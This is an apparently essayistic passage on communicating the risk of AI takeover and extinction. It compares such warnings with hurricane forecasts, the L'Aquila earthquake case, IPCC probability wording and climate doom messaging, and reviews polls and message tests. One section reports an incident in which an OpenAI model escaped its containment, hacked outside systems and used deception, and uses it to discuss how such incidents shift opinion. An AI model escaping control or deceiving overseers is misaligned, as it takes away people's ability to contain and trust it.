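where p is the chance of ice, L is the loss if the roads freeze unsalted, and C is the cost of salting. Here that means any chance above one in six. If the chance is 25% on each of four nights, salting every time costs $4,000 and prevents an average loss of $6,000, though ice forms on only one of the nights. Three of the four warnings are false alarms, and the town was right to act on all of them.

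A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of ice is well calibrated if ice follows a quarter of those warnings. The forecast gives the town the same reason to salt the roads as a claim that they *will* freeze, which would be wrong three times out of four. The same reasoning can justify precautions against an AI takeover even at fairly low odds, because the loss would be enormous, but it doesn't justify saying that a takeover will happen.

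In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers used temperature forecasts and advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, and earned money according to how well they did. People whose advice included the most false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often. This "cry wolf" effect was modest, and making false alarms slightly less common didn't significantly improve people's decisions. But telling people the probability of freezing made them both more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding when to salt.

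The volunteers could learn from many nights how reliable the forecasts were, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction. A probability can also backfire if it is for the wrong event. In the Miami experiment, telling people that the hurricane's eye had a 55% chance of coming ashore in their county weakened the effect of the other messages on their plans to leave. They may have taken the other 45% as their chance of being safe, although a storm surge can drown people far from the eye. People who hear only the odds of extinction from AI might likewise take the remainder as their chance of being safe.

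Since Katrina, the Weather Service has built probabilities into its hurricane maps. For each place, they show a "reasonable" worst case, which for wind means a speed with about a 10% chance of being exceeded. Goldsmith and colleagues illustrate this with Hurricane Wilma in 2005. About 36 hours before landfall, the most likely forecast for the Miami area was only tropical-storm winds, and few people would have done much to prepare for those. A map of the 10% case would have shown hurricane-force winds or worse. Wilma did bring hurricane-force winds, just short of the level that counts as a major hurricane, and caused more than $21 billion in damage. The method's designers chose an example that suits it, but the method does let forecasters describe a disaster vividly without predicting that it will happen.

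### L'Aquila and the opposite mistake

Officials can also be too sure that people are safe. In early 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was making unofficial earthquake predictions from radon gas measurements. At the end of March, one of his predictions caused panic in the nearby town of Sulmona, but no large earthquake struck there. On 31 March, the government sent a group of scientific experts to L'Aquila, partly to calm people. According to the minutes of their meeting, one seismologist said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

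The public heard a much more soothing message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. He told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter asked whether everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local one. Seismologists hold that small tremors make a large earthquake slightly more likely, not less, though the odds usually stay low.

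Six days later, in the middle of the night, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outdoors after a tremor, and two noticeable ones had struck in the hours before. Some survivors said their relatives had stayed in bed because of the official reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists but only reduced De Bernardinis's sentence.

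Officials answered a false alarm with a claim that was just as unsupported. They could have truthfully said that a large earthquake was unlikely but a little more likely than usual, which would have given people no reason to abandon a sensible habit. Isaac Cline, who worked for the Weather Bureau in Galveston, made a similar mistake in the 1890s. He wrote that it was "impossible for any cyclone to materially injure the city" (Click2Houston, *Reflecting on lessons from Galveston's Great Storm 125 years later*, 2025). The hurricane of 1900 killed at least 6,000 people there.

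Some replies to the extinction warning are as absolute as the warning itself. Reason's headline was *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, and Gary Marcus titled his reply to Coxon *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. A critic who finds a weakness in the argument that everyone will die has reason to lower their estimate of the odds, but hasn't shown that people are safe, just as the quiet night in Sulmona didn't show that.

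### What anyone can check

Forecasters know within days where a hurricane landed and how strong it was. They can also check over the years whether it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and adjust their forecasts if it doesn't. No one can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it can happen only once and no one would be alive afterward to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

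A date makes an extinction forecast partly checkable, but only if the forecaster was confident. Suppose one person gives a 99% chance that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2030, and another gives 10%. If people are still alive in 2031, that result favours the second forecast by 90 to 1, because the first person gave it a 1% chance and the second gave it 90%. The same result barely separates the second person from someone who saw no danger at all, since 100% against 90% is a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. A safe decade would therefore be only weak evidence against Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years. Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill us all by the end of this decade would also, strictly, be consistent with our survival, though many listeners would probably remember it as a prediction that failed.

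Claims made alongside the warning are easier to test. By September 2027 it should be clearer whether Amodei was right to worry about AI agents taking over the internet. By 2029 it should be clearer whether AI has outperformed human researchers, as heads of AI companies said it could. Someone who makes many such forecasts, with odds, can build a record that others can score. A good record would show that the speaker understands how quickly AI is improving. It would be much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would spare anyone, because none of those forecasts tests that.

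## What climate warnings show

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI among familiar subjects of public warnings, and people have argued for almost forty years about how to describe it. Scientists can check some of their forecasts against each year's temperature measurements, but they have no set of past cases to show how often warming ends in the collapse of civilisation. The possible outcomes range from harms that have already begun, such as deadlier heatwaves, to collapse or even extinction, which experts dispute.

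### Fixed meanings for words like "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors a scale for words of probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined seven terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
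| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges for "likely" and "very likely" overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance fits both. Authors should use the most informative term that applies. If they know enough to give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, they should give that instead.

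The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and separately rates agreement among experts as low, medium or high. If scientists poorly understand what determines an outcome, IPCC authors report only those two ratings. They may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Someone who applied these rules to the claim that an AI takeover would kill everyone would probably have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no odds.

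That would be honest but of little use to a government. The guidance partly addresses this by encouraging authors to describe improbable outcomes that would be very large or irreversible, in words if they have no figures. It also suggests judging a cause and its effect separately, so an author can be fairly sure that an event would be disastrous and still doubt that it will happen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has this conditional form, though an IPCC author would also have to set out the evidence that everyone would die.

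Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest reporting both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. This advice fits AI badly, because listeners might mistake the chance of surviving an AI takeover for the chance of a good life.

### What readers take the words to mean

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested the IPCC's wording on 25 groups of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. In one sentence, the IPCC called it "very likely" that heatwaves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%, but most readers took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, and only a small minority gave an answer in the official range. In general, people interpreted the IPCC's terms for both high and low probabilities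 as closer to 50% than it intended.

When other participants saw the numerical range printed beside the word, the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions doubled for the most extreme words. This reduces the problem, but doubling a small share can still leave most readers outside the range. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported Budescu's warning that the IPCC's message could be "diluted" because most readers interpret the terms conservatively. In a paper for an expert meeting in Oslo, which the IPCC (2016) published, Budescu proposed always giving words and numbers together and letting authors narrow the range when the data allowed, for example to "Likely (65%–75%)".

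Using probability words without numbers could badly distort a debate about extinction, where many of the estimates are extreme. Suppose one expert writes that a takeover would be "very likely" to kill everyone, meaning 95%, and another writes that this is "very unlikely", meaning 5%. If readers take these words to mean 70% and 30%, they will think the experts disagree by 40 percentage points instead of 90. Budescu's earlier work in the United States also found that people's interpretations of such words varied with their ideology and their views on climate change.

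For a campaigner who thinks there is a 95% chance that everyone will die, saying "95%" is clearer than saying "everyone dies" in the expectation that listeners will discount anything weaker. Some listeners will take "everyone dies" literally, and the others will each discount it by their own amount.

### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments on 4,150 people. In one of them, people took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. After "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 20% after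 "a small possibility".

"Unlikely" also makes scientists seem more divided. In another experiment, people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3 °C, and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average was 42 for the version that called this "unlikely", 40 for one that said warming would likely *not* reach 3 °C, 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for a probability of 10–33%. Juanchich and colleagues think this happens because people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone more confident. They recommend saying "a small probability" for improbable dangers. In an earlier study using a computer game, people were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

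Someone who thinks extinction is improbable but worth preventing therefore has a reason to speak of "a small chance that everyone dies". The phrase keeps attention on the danger without overstating the odds. It might also make listeners think that AI experts agree more than they do, so the speaker would still need to mention that experts disagree. The effect on perceived agreement weakened when a projection was more extreme than participants already expected, as human extinction would be for many people.

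### Bounded and unbounded uncertainty

In an experiment published in 2019 by Lauren Howe and colleagues, a representative sample of Americans read scientists' predictions about rising seas. Some people saw only the most likely rise, while others also saw the worst case, or both the best and worst cases. Adding both cases increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message, but adding only the worst case did not. The increase was modest, 4.9 percentage points on one measure, though it held across education levels and political parties.

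Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects of rising seas "worse in unpredictable ways" (Stanford University, 2019). This cancelled the benefit of giving both ends of the range. People seem to like uncertainty with limits and to be put off by hearing that nobody knows the limits. The researchers' own account, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, advises scientists to weigh the effects of each kind of disclosure. Howe suggested that they could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify.

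A warning that mentions only extinction resembles the version in the experiment that gave only the worst case. The experiment suggests that people might accept such a warning more readily if it also described the mildest outcome the speaker considers plausible. For an AI takeover, that might be a future in which nearly everyone lives but humanity never regains control.

A takeover might kill anywhere from almost nobody to everybody. That range rules out almost nothing, so it is less useful to listeners than a sea-level forecast, which rules out most heights. Listeners therefore also need to know how likely the speaker thinks each outcome is. The speaker then has to admit that these odds are personal guesses, an admission similar to the sentence about storm surges.

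Howe's advice is also harder to follow honestly with AI. Storm surge complicates a forecast that scientists can otherwise put limits on, but AI risk has no agreed limits, and that is one of the main facts about it. A speaker who left this out to seem more credible would mislead people. Including it may not hurt the speaker's credibility much. The storm-surge sentence wiped out a gain in trust, but the researchers did not report that it made people trust scientists less than a single estimate would have.

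### Shares and trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of gloomy climate messages. It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or messages, or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. The gloomy message told people who worried about melting glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported and whether they would share a climate tip on social media. Finally, they could get up to eight real trees planted by doing a dull task, which was to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each completed page paid for one tree.

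The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message, but people who read it planted fewer trees than people who read Dickens. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change.

Despair may explain the drop in tree planting, since planting a few trees can seem pointless in the face of a catastrophe. Boredom may also explain it, because the messages that reduced planting took the longest to get through and people will spend only so much time on a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The sharing result doesn't show that people would spread the gloomy message itself, because they were deciding whether to post a tip about eating less meat and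 dairy.

The gloomy message increased sharing but reduced tree planting, so a campaign's verdict on it would have depended on which of the two it measured. Campaigners who warn about AI can easily judge a message by sharing alone, because platforms count views and shares for them. The 110 million views of Coxon's resignation post show that it reached people, but not how many of them then did anything that took effort. In the climate experiment, people who shared the tip also tended to plant more trees, whichever message they had seen. A campaigner who noticed this would naturally conclude that a message which increases sharing also increases effort, but the experiment found the opposite.

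AI campaigners mostly want new laws, so support for policies is a closer measure of what they need than tree planting or social media shares. The messages did little to raise that support. The most effective, an exercise in which people wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, raised it by 2.6 points out of 100. In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how the messages would change Americans' behaviour.

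In one experiment, a gloomy tone didn't seem to damage the speaker's credibility. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, roughly 880 people read about a climate scientist, Professor Wilson, who was pessimistic, optimistic or neutral. His average credibility was 5.01 when he was pessimistic, 5.02 when optimistic and 4.86 when neutral, and these differences could have been due to chance. His pessimism didn't make people see climate change as more dangerous either.

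### How much attention should the worst case get?

In 1988 a conference in Toronto declared that the consequences of climate change could be second only to a global nuclear war. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have neglected such outcomes ever since. The Paris Agreement drew attention to 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming, and climate scientists tend to avoid dramatic claims for fear of seeming alarmist. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3 °C, but its figures leave an 18% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The paper calls for research on how famine, war and disease could combine to cause a collapse, and for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change. It argues that understanding the worst outcomes can also prompt action, as the idea of nuclear winter prompted action on disarmament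 in the 1980s.

Kemp and colleagues separate outcomes that campaigners often treat as one. They define "global decimation risk" as the chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population and "global catastrophic risk" as the chance of losing 25%, in both cases with severe disruption to vital systems such as food. They define societal collapse and extinction separately. They consider the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous for scientific work because it depends on what people value in the long term. Their thresholds would suit a discussion of how many people an AI takeover might kill, but none of them covers a loss of control that leaves everyone alive.

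Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study the extremes but think they already get too much attention. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to pathways with very high emissions, which many experts now consider implausible. Burgess and colleagues think a more realistic high-end pathway would bring 2.1–3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and cost 2–15% of the world's economic output. They expect income per person to more than double in most countries even if growth is slow. If damage took 15% of a doubled income, people would still have 70% more than they have now.

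They also warn that exaggeration does harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, based on forecasts that proved wrong, contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. This is their strongest example, because governments used a predicted catastrophe to justify coercing people. Their evidence on mental health is weaker. In an international survey, 45% of young people said thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives, but they could have been responding to climate change itself rather than to exaggeration.

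In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp's team accuses its critics of confusing extreme warming with catastrophe. Moderate warming could still be catastrophic if societies were fragile or responded badly. The reply lists five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, and they are independent,

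P(catastrophe) = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The 99% figure is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required all five to fail, the same figures would put its probability at 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. People who argue about AI disagree in a similar way. Some pessimists think many things have to go right for humanity to survive, while many sceptics think extinction would require many failures. It helps to ask which view a speaker holds before comparing percentages.

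Later developments have supported each side on a different point. According to the Pacific news service PINA, IPCC chair Jim Skea has said that the top of the emissions range in the previous generation of climate models is no longer plausible, partly because of progress in clean energy. That supports Burgess and colleagues. But Skea added that the range of possible warming may not narrow as much, because scientists are still unsure how the climate will respond. He urged people not to confuse emissions with warming, a distinction Kemp and colleagues had also made.

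The two sides disagreed about how much attention the worst case deserves compared with more likely outcomes, though neither wanted to stop studying it. A campaigner who takes extinction from AI seriously can also ask how much attention it deserves compared with more likely outcomes.

### Twelve years

In October 2018, the IPCC published a special report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5 °C. In the pathways that did so with little or no overshoot, global net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached zero around 2050. The Guardian reported in its headline that we had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. The following January, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later mocked critics for taking this literally. Within four months, public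 descriptions of the 2030 emissions milestone had changed to a deadline for preventing a catastrophe, and then to a date for the end of the world.

Kemp and colleagues credit the special report with a "groundswell of public concern", and a simple number probably helped it spread. But Myles Allen, a physicist and one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters in April 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. Harm had already begun, he wrote, and every half a degree mattered. The same year, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in Nature Climate Change that setting a deadline was dangerous because people might become cynical or give up once it passed, and governments in a hurry might adopt reckless emergency measures.

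The world is now on course to miss the 2030 milestone by a wide margin. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025, by which time they should have been falling steeply for years. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. The Paris limit refers to a long-term average, so one hot year doesn't break it, but the UN Environment Programme said in November 2025 that the average would very likely pass 1.5 °C within a decade.

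The world will still be here in 2031. People who remember the slogan as a prediction that the world would end may decide that it was a false alarm, and those who remember it as a last chance may decide that it is too late to act. Both would be wrong, because the IPCC's concern was justified and 1.7 °C of warming would do less damage than 2 °C. Skea tried to prevent the second reaction in 2023, soon after his election as IPCC chair. He told German journalists that the world would be more dangerous if it passed 1.5 °C but would not end, and that constantly telling people they were doomed to extinction would paralyse them. In October 2025 Bill Gates also criticised what he called a doomsday view of climate change, and wrote that it would not lead to humanity's demise. He does not seem to object to extinction warnings in general, since he signed the one about AI in 2023.

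Climate damage mostly grows gradually, with some sudden shifts, so no single year divides safety from disaster. AI could have a real point of no return, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but they don't give a year for it. Coxon does give a deadline, the "end of the decade", which falls in the same year as the climate slogan's.

The IPCC set 2030 as a deadline for something governments could do and anyone could later measure. A campaigner who needs a date for AI could likewise call for a law, in force before 2029, that gives governments the power to stop a dangerous training run. Company heads have said that AI could outperform human researchers by 2029. If AI progressed more slowly, the law would have come early, but the campaigner would not have wrongly predicted the end of the world.

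## What happens when people hear warnings about AI

A few studies, most of them small, have also tested warnings about AI directly. Some measured which message people preferred, and others measured whether a message changed what people believed or which policies they supported. Hardly any measured what people did. A message that does well on one measure may do badly on another, as when the gloomy climate message increased sharing but reduced tree planting.

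### A contest between themes

In the message test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, existential risk came last of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three short messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

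Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored well, and did so more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, compares messages with one another. In its simplest form, each message gets a score of

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

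Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some will almost certainly score below zero, even if every message would move people to act. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 15 readers in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10. People who saw both would tend to pick jobs, and extinction could finish last even though it persuades people. One theme would also come first even if no message persuaded anybody. The test can help a campaigner who has room for only one message, but it doesn't show that a warning of extinction fails when people hear it alone, or that it weakens a message about jobs when a speaker combines the two.

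The answers also depend on people's guesses about what would move them, and in the large climate study neither academics nor the public could predict such effects accurately. Focus groups gave a reason to doubt even the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could write on a theme. One of the mental health messages, which began "AI was a good therapist", did so badly that it pulled the theme's average score below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Weak wording could also have lowered the score for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so a dislike of hearing about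 mass death probably isn't the only reason existential risk came last.

About two weeks earlier, a poll for the Future of Life Institute had found what looks like the opposite. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). When people rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, they gave the most support to those about human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

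Both results can be right, because the questions differed. The Institute's pollsters described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and then asked why nobody should build them, and job loss is a weaker reason than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act. Someone can think extinction is the best reason not to build superintelligence and still be more likely to sign a petition about their own job.

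Each organisation got a survey result that suited its strategy. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigns to begin with everyday harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. These aims don't make either survey wrong, but a campaigner who quotes only one will give a lopsided picture.

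Enfeeblement and concentrated power are closer to disempowerment than to extinction, so the Institute's poll suggests that many people see a loss of power as a serious objection to advanced AI even apart from extinction, at least when they see it on a list.

### When a real incident replaces a prediction

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about each part. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

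In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked outside systems and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer saw the warnings about the future as far-fetched scaremongering.

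Listeners may not have trusted the executives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Soares advises speakers to point out that heads of AI companies share the fear of extinction. That may still help with listeners who assume that only people outside the industry worry, but it seems to have little effect on conservatives.

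The incident probably explains some of the change between rounds, but Engagious had also changed the script. In the second version, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Focus groups usually have around ten members, so a few talkative people can sway the result. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research, which matters because the summary recommends "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails".

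Fortune (2026) gives several possible reasons why Coxon's resignation post spread further than earlier warnings: the same incident, public worry about jobs and data centres, and Coxon's air of authority. All of these were present at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

An incident like this shows that an AI system can escape its developers' control and do things that would be crimes if a person did them, but it doesn't show that a more powerful system could seize control of the world. It shows even less about whether anyone would survive. A speaker who describes the incident and then says "so everyone will die" is using good evidence for one claim to make listeners accept another. The speaker can avoid this by saying which part of the warning the incident supports and giving separate reasons for the rest.

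Participants in the first round had supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The proposals included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. A campaigner who wants only such measures may therefore not need to persuade anyone that extinction is possible. But none of the six would stop companies from building superintelligence, so this finding doesn't help someone who thinks only a ban would be enough. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits America set for itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

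Short stories, like real events, can make a danger vivid. In an older experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story written in 2023 about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, and others gave statistics on how many people the problem affected. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

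The most compelling story described a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, the only one of the four risks that hadn't yet happened. That result is useful to campaigners because extinction has no past victims to describe. But readers became more concerned about an invented case than about real ones, so greater concern doesn't show that a story has left people better informed.

### How far one talk or article moves people

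At Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from broad ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated these figures from the midpoints, so the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle of the group change their answers. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

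Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is closer to a measure of policy support. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Total agreement was already 93%, so it had little room to rise.

The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same questions twice in one evening. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, although their answers were anonymous. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill out the second. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and wrote the paper with the event's moderator.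 The event probably changed some minds, particularly among newcomers, but by how much is uncertain.

A short reading session had a clearer effect on some beliefs than on others. For Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers compared opinions before and after with a statistic called the Bayes factor:

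Bayes factor = probability of the results if opinions shifted / probability of the results if they didn't

A value near 1 means that the results favour neither explanation. For the belief that AI is good for society, the value was about 147,000, so the packet almost certainly weakened that belief. For confidence in safety testing, which also fell, it was about 37. The results on losing control were inconclusive, and the packet seems to have made little or no difference to whether people thought AI would replace human workers.

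Reading about catastrophe made people think worse of AI in general without clearly convincing them that humans might lose control of it. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest change. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to interpret, and this part of the study again had no comparison group. Even so, the result gives campaigners a reason to ask listeners afterwards what they now expect to happen, because general gloom about AI could easily be mistaken for an understanding of the warning.

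The fall in confidence in safety testing could also hurt campaigns for compulsory tests. Someone who hears that AI is dangerous and concludes that tests are useless might support a ban but see little point in requiring tests.

The main part of the experiment compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", with versions that avoided such language. Among 718 readers, the difference had little or no effect on most opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Warning of extinction rather than disempowerment changes the substance, so their result is no reason to treat the two as interchangeable.

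### Fear, hope and present harms

After campaigners called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, an earlier experiment on 1,200 Americans tested the tone of warnings about existential and catastrophic risk from AI. It compared a frightening appeal, a hopeful one and a mixture of the two with no appeal. The frightening appeal raised people's estimates of the risk the most. All three appeals increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work.

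This fits the research on health warnings, in which fear appeals worked better when people heard that the recommended action was effective. But fear had the clearest effect on support for the six-month pause. The best tone may therefore depend on what the campaigner wants. People who think regulation can make AI safe have reason to support it, while a pause appeals more to people who are simply alarmed. Both frightening and hopeful messages made people more willing to look for information and discuss the subject, but nobody checked whether they did.

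Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics claim. Their three online experiments, published in 2025, included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present harms or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Neuroscience News reported that people were already more worried about the present problems.

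Both sides of the argument over present harms can cite these experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues are right that everyday harms worry people more than extinction does, but warning about extinction as well doesn't appear to make people care less about those harms. The experiments measured attitudes shortly after people had read a few headlines. Front-page space is limited, so months of coverage about extinction could still crowd out other stories, even if readers remain just as concerned about bias.

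### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of voters agreed, but in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% of them disagreed with the statement, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups their reasons by theme.

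The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change. Younger people made this kind of objection more often than older people. About 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and about 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Much smaller groups thought that people would always control AI, that its benefits mattered more or that the whole idea was science fiction.

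About 31% of the sample disagreed, and 23% of those people rejected extinction, which is only about 7% of everyone surveyed. Some of them still saw other dangers. For example, one thought governments using AI against their own people were a greater threat than a rogue AI, and another wanted careful monitoring. A warning about permanent loss of control might have persuaded a few of these people, but it would have done little for the larger group who objected that climate change or nuclear war was more urgent.

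These answers are mostly out of date. One person felt safe because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another because companies had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Few people would find either reason comforting after a model has escaped its test environment. But the answers show that people can reject a sentence about extinction because of the comparison attached to it. To find out whether "extinction" itself puts people off, a speaker would need to test the word without "pandemics and nuclear war" beside it.

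### What Americans believe now

Several pollsters asked about extinction in 2026, most of them in September, after Coxon's post. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) appears to cover the same poll. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. The table compares these polls' figures with Quinnipiac's and an older one from YouGov.

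| Date | What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | They are concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% | Future of Life Institute |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| September 2026 | There is a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds | The Express Tribune |
| September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

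The last three rows come from different questions, so they don't show that fear surged over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully say both that they are concerned about it and that it isn't likely. Fear may well have grown after Coxon's post, but showing that would require answers to the same question at different times.

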